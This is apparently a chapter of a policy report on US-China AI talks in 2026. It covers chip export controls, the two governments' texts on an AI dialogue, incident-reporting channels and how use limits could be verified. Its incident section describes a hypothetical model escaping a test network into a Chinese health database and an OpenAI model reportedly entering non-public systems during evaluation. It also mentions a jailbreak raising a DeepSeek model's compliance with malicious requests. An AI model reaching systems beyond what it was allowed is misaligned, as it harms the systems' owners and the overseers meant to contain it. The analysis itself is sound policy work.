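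Huang could not easily use this argument, because he rejects its premise. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. Without that premise, the case for dialogue has to rest on preventing deliberate attacks and military accidents. Deliberate attacks are harder to negotiate over, since each government might want to carry some out.

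The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, recommends using the official dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It argues that this would keep options open and does not require trusting Beijing now. Verification methods take time to develop, and governments that wait for an emergency will not have them in time.

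The Chinese scholars Fu Ying and Zhao Hai had both called publicly for cooperation or renewed official talks before Huang spoke. A later analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examined Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause in AI development. According to the analysis, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the United States and China would both have to take part. This explains why an agreement would be necessary, but it is not evidence of whether Beijing would accept one.

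China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more optimistic. It argues that tariffs and export controls failed to change how American firms behaved in China because business ties were too deep. Only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, so governments that act soon could still set rules for them. The small number would help inspectors, though less with models that laboratories have already released for anyone to download.

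### Promises that are hard to check

Most of the criticism of Huang's proposal was about enforcement. ChinaTalk called it "willfully naïve" to think that dialogue would stop people using AI for cyberattacks, and said that President Obama's cyber truce with Xi had lasted "maybe three months". That is too harsh on the truce, since FireEye still saw few intrusions eight months after the 2015 pledge, though the pledge may not have been the cause. ChinaTalk also mentioned Chinese hackers in American power grids, ports and pipelines, but the pledge covered only commercial theft, so these intrusions do not show that China broke it.

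A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would be harder to check than the 2015 pledge. Security companies that detect an intruder may not be able to tell whether a person or a model found the way in. A government could also use a model to collect thousands of unknown software flaws and keep them for a war, and until it used them there would be no victim to report it. Inspectors would need to see what the government asks its models to do, and neither country would allow that for its intelligence agencies.

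The difficulty is smaller if the ban covers the target instead of the tool. The Digital Economy group's proposal of October 2025 would ban attacks on AI data centres and critical infrastructure by any means. The victim of such an attack would at least know that somebody had broken the rule, though secret preparations would still be hard to detect.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea of a joint pause in AI development an extremely complex form of arms control. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Huang's limits on use would not require a halt to research, which makes them easier to accept but leaves each side free to build the capability it has promised not to use.

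Critics also worry about what China would learn from the talks. They already had an example in the request for access to Mythos in Singapore, which Anthropic refused. By July 2026 the White House's top science official was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training Kimi on the answers of Anthropic's models. Moonshot would not have needed a meeting to do this, so cancelling talks would not prevent it. But the accusation gives American companies a reason to share less and makes useful technical exchanges harder to arrange.

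Beijing might also attend meetings in the hope that Washington will postpone new chip rules while talks continue. On one reading of the 2015 pledge, China won credit for a pause it had already planned. A delay in chip rules is a danger only if Washington treats restraint on chips as a condition for meeting. Washington could keep tightening the rules during talks, which is roughly what Amodei wants.

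### A lead first, or alongside

Amodei opposes chip sales to China more strongly than almost anyone else in the industry. In January 2026 he said that selling advanced chips there was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang called such comparisons "lunacy" when Patel raised them. Patel took the more careful position that a chip is not a nuclear weapon but can run a model that enables a kind of weapon.

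Yet Amodei also wants talks. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his proposal that the United States seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline. Anthropic's official view is similar. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor within Washington's control in keeping China from closing the gap.

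Anthropic's May paper proposes extending the American lead in AI models, then at least several months, to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It argues that if the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would leave time for testing and regulation. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a leader with a larger advantage can take more safety precautions. Anthropic also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, and says productive talks are most likely when the American advantage is large.

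The argument about time depends on how American companies use the time. Anthropic's nearest competitors are in the United States, and a longer lead over China would not slow them down. Amodei recognises this in his September essay, where he proposes, before discussing China, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. If they cannot agree, they may use up the lead racing each other.

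Anthropic's evidence about Chinese safety practices also supports earlier talks. Its paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic presents this as a reason for America to stay ahead. But anyone can download a DeepSeek model, and a two-year American lead would not make that model refuse more requests, whereas helping Chinese developers test and protect their models might.

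The claim about leverage is more doubtful. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking machines with each other, deny them to adversaries, and make membership in their group steadily more attractive. Any country that met the group's standards could join, and ideally all would. To do so, China would have to accept rules written by its rivals in exchange for technology it is trying to make itself. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

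In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei writes in his June essay that a country three years behind in AI might be like a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may agree to talk as they fall behind, but they will also have more reason to steal models or to attack before the gap becomes too wide.

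### Do the controls spoil the talks?

The Cairo Review essay argues that the chip controls have blocked an international system for AI safety and will continue to do so, because no such system can work without China and the controls drive China away. The best evidence for this is the 2024 Geneva session, where the Chinese delegation soon turned from AI risks to export controls. But the prediction was too strong. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to new talks while most of the controls were still in force, so Beijing had evidently not made their removal a condition of meeting.

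The weaker claim, that controls make it harder to agree once talks begin, is more convincing. Chinese officials who believe Washington wants to hold their country back have reason to suspect that a proposed safety rule has the same purpose. Selling more chips would not necessarily remove that suspicion, since Chinese companies ordered few H200s even after Washington approved their export.

Using the chip controls to protect a lead also conflicts with using them to bargain. If Washington would lift them in exchange for a safety agreement, Beijing has a reason to negotiate, but the United States gives up some of its lead in the deal. If Washington would never lift them, the lead is safer, but China faces the same controls whether or not it cooperates. "Holding the line" points to the second policy, so the leverage would have to come from something else. Salib suggests threatening to restrict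 trade, which would leave the chip controls in place but expose American companies to retaliation, as China's limits on rare earths have already shown.

Congress may further reduce the president's room to bargain. Amodei's June essay calls the MATCH Act "a good first step". ChinaTalk sees an advantage in Congress writing such limits into law, because the president could tell Xi that he had no power to change them, and China would gain less by retaliating. By the same reasoning, the president could no longer offer to relax them in return for an agreement on how China uses AI.

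## Official talks resume, May to December 2026

A month after Huang's interview, the two governments agreed to start talking about AI again. President Trump flew to Beijing in mid-May 2026 for the first of three meetings with Xi Jinping by the end of November. According to Fudan University, Huang was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the trip, but he boarded the president's plane on 13 May while it refuelled in Alaska. Much of the speculation before the visit was about chips. After the visit, China announced a new government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

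The first session took four months to arrange, and expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides might agree on basic definitions, such as what makes a model "frontier". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, it was mostly the Americans who had raised the dangers of advanced AI.

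Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said the two men had led the "first" dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of trade talks, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the Geneva session had taken place two years earlier. Bessent called the New York meeting as a whole "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). But people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short and that specific questions would wait until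 November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

Economic officials led both sides in 2026, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the Geneva session. He Lifeng far outranks the diplomat who led the Chinese team in Geneva, and he and Bessent can make deals that span several subjects. Neither runs an agency that tests AI models or monitors computer networks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's statement that follow-up work would go through the trade mechanism, so a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks too. On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman when the next session would be and how senior the officials would be. She suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

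### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The two texts are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft.

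| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish", for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish", for "AI incidents" |

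Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. As long as "super intelligence" is only Trump's word for AI, the two texts mean the same thing, but the difference in wording could matter in a dispute. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a failure could argue that an ordinary program had caused it and that the channel was for more powerful systems.

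The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, which fits the meeting in New York, but in the Chinese text the two sides still have to set it up. Both texts describe the incident channel as something still to come. A session in October would have met a deadline of "by November" but not one of "in November", and both deadlines had passed by 1 December.

The texts' similarities are more important than their differences. The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views", and neither text names any use of AI that the two countries will avoid. Huang had wanted an agreement on what not to use AI for. The September summit set up a dialogue where the countries could discuss such an agreement, but did not produce one.

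The Chinese text also records, outside its eight points, that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had agreed to speed up this work. There would then be two lines of communication, and nobody has said which one an officer should use if an AI weapon goes wrong.

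### What was written and what was only said in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the nonprofit behind the unofficial Digital Economy group, what the Americans wanted from the dialogue. The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The Digital Economy group had also wanted official talks to focus on testing, though there is no evidence that Bessent took the idea from it.

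According to Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese negotiators had incident reporting on their agenda, as Bessent did. They also wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk and to bring more countries into the discussion. Neither point appears in accounts of Bessent's speech, and Washington has resisted including more countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump accepted this proposal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", without saying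 what these would forbid. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not go into a definition.

The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He listed this among the trip's major achievements. Neither government put it in a written statement after the meeting. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen and was well placed to know what was said, but he also had a reason to make the trip sound productive.

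His words, as quoted by AsiaOne, describe at least two rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, taken literally, covers a program that reroutes a supply truck. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a commander could approve an operation on Monday and let a swarm of drones choose every target until Friday. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because it includes a person who watches a screen but has no authority to intervene.

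Unlike the understanding that Bessent described, the 2024 statement exists in writing in both Washington and Beijing. In mid-2026, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, and no other concrete one had been made public by early December.

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump thought regulation could hamper innovation. A bilateral channel suits both positions, because Trump was rejecting rules for everyone and Xi was asking for coordination between two countries. But China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that, while it was willing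 to continue the dialogue with Washington, the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). If Beijing insists on that role for the United Nations, the two sides will disagree about where to take any limit they draft.

It is unclear whether the session promised for November took place. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, described the next exchange as set for November. Public accounts up to 5 December record no separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance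 the dialogue. But that conversation could not have settled the technical questions that negotiators had put off in September. The next obvious occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

### An incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing a new model on its own network, and the model gets onto the internet and enters a Chinese province's health insurance database. Chinese security officers would have good reason to suspect espionage, because spies also steal health records. OpenAI has disclosed a similar incident from June 2026, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

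The company notices six hours later and must decide whether to tell its government. The September texts are agreements between governments and put no duty on companies. The Chinese negotiators wanted November's session to settle how quickly each side must report, but a deadline of, say, 12 hours does little if it runs only from the time a company chooses to tell its government.

An American official then has to decide whether this is an incident, a word the texts do not define. Bessent spoke of a "serious" incident involving the sender's own models, and here nobody has been hurt. A low threshold would overload the line. If American models exceeded their permitted limits 300 times a year and six of those cases involved Chinese systems, reporting all of them would produce almost one message a day, 98% of them irrelevant to China. With a high threshold, such as deaths or large financial losses,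 the health database case would go unreported until it was too late for a warning to help. One workable rule would be to report any case in which a model enters a computer in the other country without permission, whatever the damage.

Bessent's wording also leaves a gap where incidents may be most common. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, and Bessent complained on 20 November of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If a gang in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would be responsible for reporting the attack, and Beijing may not even know about it.

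The channel also needs someone in Beijing to answer it, and public statements do not say who will staff it. Bessent and He Lifeng cannot be available at all hours, so each side needs a duty officer who understands computer intrusions and is allowed to reply before the leadership has settled on a position. Without that permission, the line could go unanswered, as others did in 2001 and 2023. Using the channel for minor matters first would help, because officials who regularly exchange routine notices are more likely to answer an urgent one. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

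Deciding what to say in the message is harder. The Chinese need to know when the model got in, which addresses it came from, whether it is still running and how to block it. They do not need its design or training data. The Americans would also have to decide whether to reveal the software flaw it used. Keeping the flaw secret would leave the database open to the next intruder and make the warning look like cover for spying, but revealing it would give Beijing a tool that may also work on American systems. They could first report the flaw to the software's maker and tell the Chinese about it once a repair is ready, though this would delay the disclosure by some days. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive.

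Then the Chinese must decide whether to believe it, and the timing of the warning matters more than its wording. Suppose they think an accident and deliberate spying are equally likely. They expect a government that had a real accident to warn them before they notice in 60% of cases, and a spying government to do so in only 5%, as a cover story. An early warning then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 92%. If they find the intruder first and ask about it, suppose they expect an innocent government to call it an accident in 95% of cases and a guilty one to do so in 80%. That answer raises the probability only from 50% to 54%, so a channel is of little use if it delivers the truth after they have found the intruder.

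Finally, the warning may be wrong. The Americans might discover on the second day that a criminal gang had broken into the database and that their model had never escaped. They need an agreed way to withdraw the warning and explain why, and some assurance that Beijing won't hold the mistake against them. Otherwise officials will wait until they are certain, and their warnings will come too late. The Chinese negotiators also raised the opposite problem of what to do about a government that fails to report. Penalizing governments for not reporting would encourage too many warnings, while penalizing them for false warnings would encourage too few. The published terms include neither penalty. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

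The most capable models are American, so at first Washington would probably send Beijing more warnings about escaped models than it received, and each warning it sent would reveal something about what an American company was building. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would require American officials to accept that they might tell China more than they learn.

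### Five possible limits on use

Unlike an incident channel, which deals with accidents, a use limit such as Huang wanted deals with deliberate uses of AI. It will last only if both governments want it or each can detect the other's violations. Five candidate limits differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Limit on AI | Shared interest | Whether a breach would show | How the other side could check |
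|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a nuclear launch | Strong | Not before a launch | Inspecting command systems, which neither side would allow |
| Using military force without a human | Mixed | The attack would, the missing human would not | Records of human approval, shown after an incident |
| Cyberattacks | Weak for spying, stronger for power grids | The damage often would, the culprit might not | Monitoring what large data centres run |
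| Making biological weapons | Strong | Perhaps never | Testing models for dangerous knowledge |
| Spread to non-state groups | Strong against theft, weak against open release | A public release at once, a theft perhaps not | Watching releases, inspecting security |

The nuclear limit has lasted without any way to verify compliance because neither government is much tempted to break it. A leader gains little by giving a program the power to start a nuclear war. This made the limit the natural first agreement, but it also makes it a poor model for the others.

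Armed forces are tempted to remove humans from smaller decisions. A drone whose radio link is jammed must either choose its own target or come home, and the side that lets it choose will have an advantage. An enemy who sees the explosion can't tell whether anyone approved it. Each army could keep tamper-proof records of who authorised what and show them after an accident. The records would help with a single disputed strike, but they could not prove that every other strike had been recorded. Even this requires the two governments to decide what "involved" and "major" mean, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that they have.

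Even the Digital Economy group's proposed ban on cyberattacks against certain targets would not solve the problem of governments preparing attacks in advance. A government can break into a power grid's computers years before a war, and the victim may find out only when the power goes out.

The two countries' interests match best on biological weapons, since an epidemic would not stop at a border. A secret government programme would still be almost impossible to detect through its use of AI, because a few servers could run the model. But each side can check whether the other's companies are giving the public help with making such weapons. American testers can download open Chinese models, remove their safeguards and measure what information they can provide, all without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate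 to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue must settle, and Anthropic's refusal in Singapore shows how hard it will be to agree on this. A neutral laboratory might test models from both countries and publish only a pass or a fail, though the test questions could teach somebody how to make a weapon.

An agreement to keep capable models away from terrorists and criminals would be harder to reach than it sounds, because it would require a bigger change from China than from the United States. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. Many of the strongest Chinese developers release theirs for anyone to download, and foreign customers use them for that reason. A ban on openly releasing models above some level of danger would be simple to monitor, because anyone can see a public release, but Beijing would have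 to give up a commercial advantage. A narrower promise to protect unreleased models from theft would be more acceptable. Checking it would mean letting foreigners examine a company's defences, and any weakness they found would show them how to steal the model.

If the two governments want to begin with something both could observe, the best choice may be a shared test for biological dangers in models that companies have already released. The agreement would be small and would not cover secret programmes, but neither government would have to trust the other's account of the results.

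### When checking a promise means counting chips

Research on verification is still at an early stage. Sabrina Shih compared three approaches at the Fudan workshop in March 2026. Inspectors could question staff and read records, a developer could prove mathematically that a program did what the developer claims, or equipment in the data centres could record what the chips are doing.

The third approach might work as follows for a limit on large operations, such as running a fleet of AI hackers or training a dangerous new model. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them. Devices that the owner cannot secretly alter log every job. Inspectors pick some jobs at random and run them again in a sealed room to check the log. They do not need to repeat many. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because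 the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

This works only for declared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would keep accurate logs on those and run the forbidden job on undeclared ones. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the invented rate used earlier, 50 AI hackers per eight-chip server, they alone could run about four million AI hackers. An inspection system that missed those chips would give false confidence that the rules were being followed.

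So a use limit of this kind depends on knowing where the chips are, and export controls already provide part of that knowledge. The January rule on the H200 requires tests and customer screening, which produce records that inspectors could use. The November rule gives large data centres abroad a reason to find out where their customers are headquartered. Chips that China buys legally are also easier to count than smuggled ones, which is an argument for some licensed sales, though Huang did not make it.

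Export records will never be enough, however, because only Beijing can say where Huawei's chips go. China would also expect the same inspection rights. Its inspectors would have far more computing power to examine than American inspectors would, in buildings where companies keep their most valuable secrets. At present, only Washington receives the information collected under the export controls, and the purpose of that information is to deny China chips. Beijing has little reason to help improve it without getting something in return.

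The other limits depend much less on chip tracking. A program that advises on a nuclear launch or steers a drone can run on a handful of chips, so counting data centres would not reveal it. Chip tracking would help most with mass cyberattacks and large training runs. Dialogue and chip policy cannot be separated there, because an agreement would need the kind of accounting that chip controls have begun.

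### A chip rule in the week of the summit

The Commerce Department filed its rule on rented computing power on Monday 16 November, and it took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing had three days to cancel the meeting and did not. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was friendly, with a brief hug, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent also praised the new limits on remote access in the interview where he announced the understanding on military decisions.

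Like the agreement in May, this counts against the claim that China will not discuss AI safety while the controls last. It is weaker evidence on whether the controls make talks harder, because a single summit counts heavily only against a view that made cancellation very likely. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that such a rule would make Beijing cancel 80% of the time or only 10% of the time. After a summit that went ahead, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 18%. If the first view had been that Beijing would cancel 30% of the time, its probability would fall only to 44%.

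Beijing also had reasons to go ahead that had nothing to do with AI. Xi was hosting the wider summit, and the two sides had a trade truce and $30 billion of tariff cuts on each side to settle. Snubbing Trump over a technical rule would have harmed Beijing's interests much more than dropping a working session on AI, and no public record of such a session exists. The delay may be due to ordinary disorganisation, or Beijing may have used it to show its displeasure, but no public evidence shows which.

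Washington did not hold back chip rules that week in November to protect the talks, which was the opposite worry. Yet Trump's remark about the Megaspeed case suggests that his administration may have held restrictions back before, and the November rule followed a scandal over Nvidia that made further delay awkward at home. Without the scandal, Washington might have delayed the rule until after the summit.

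The rule had also not yet hurt anyone much. Chinese companies can keep renting from their existing data centres until the grace period for licences ends in February 2027. If Washington refuses those licences and the AI dialogue still meets in the spring, that will be better evidence than Shenzhen that the two policies can coexist.
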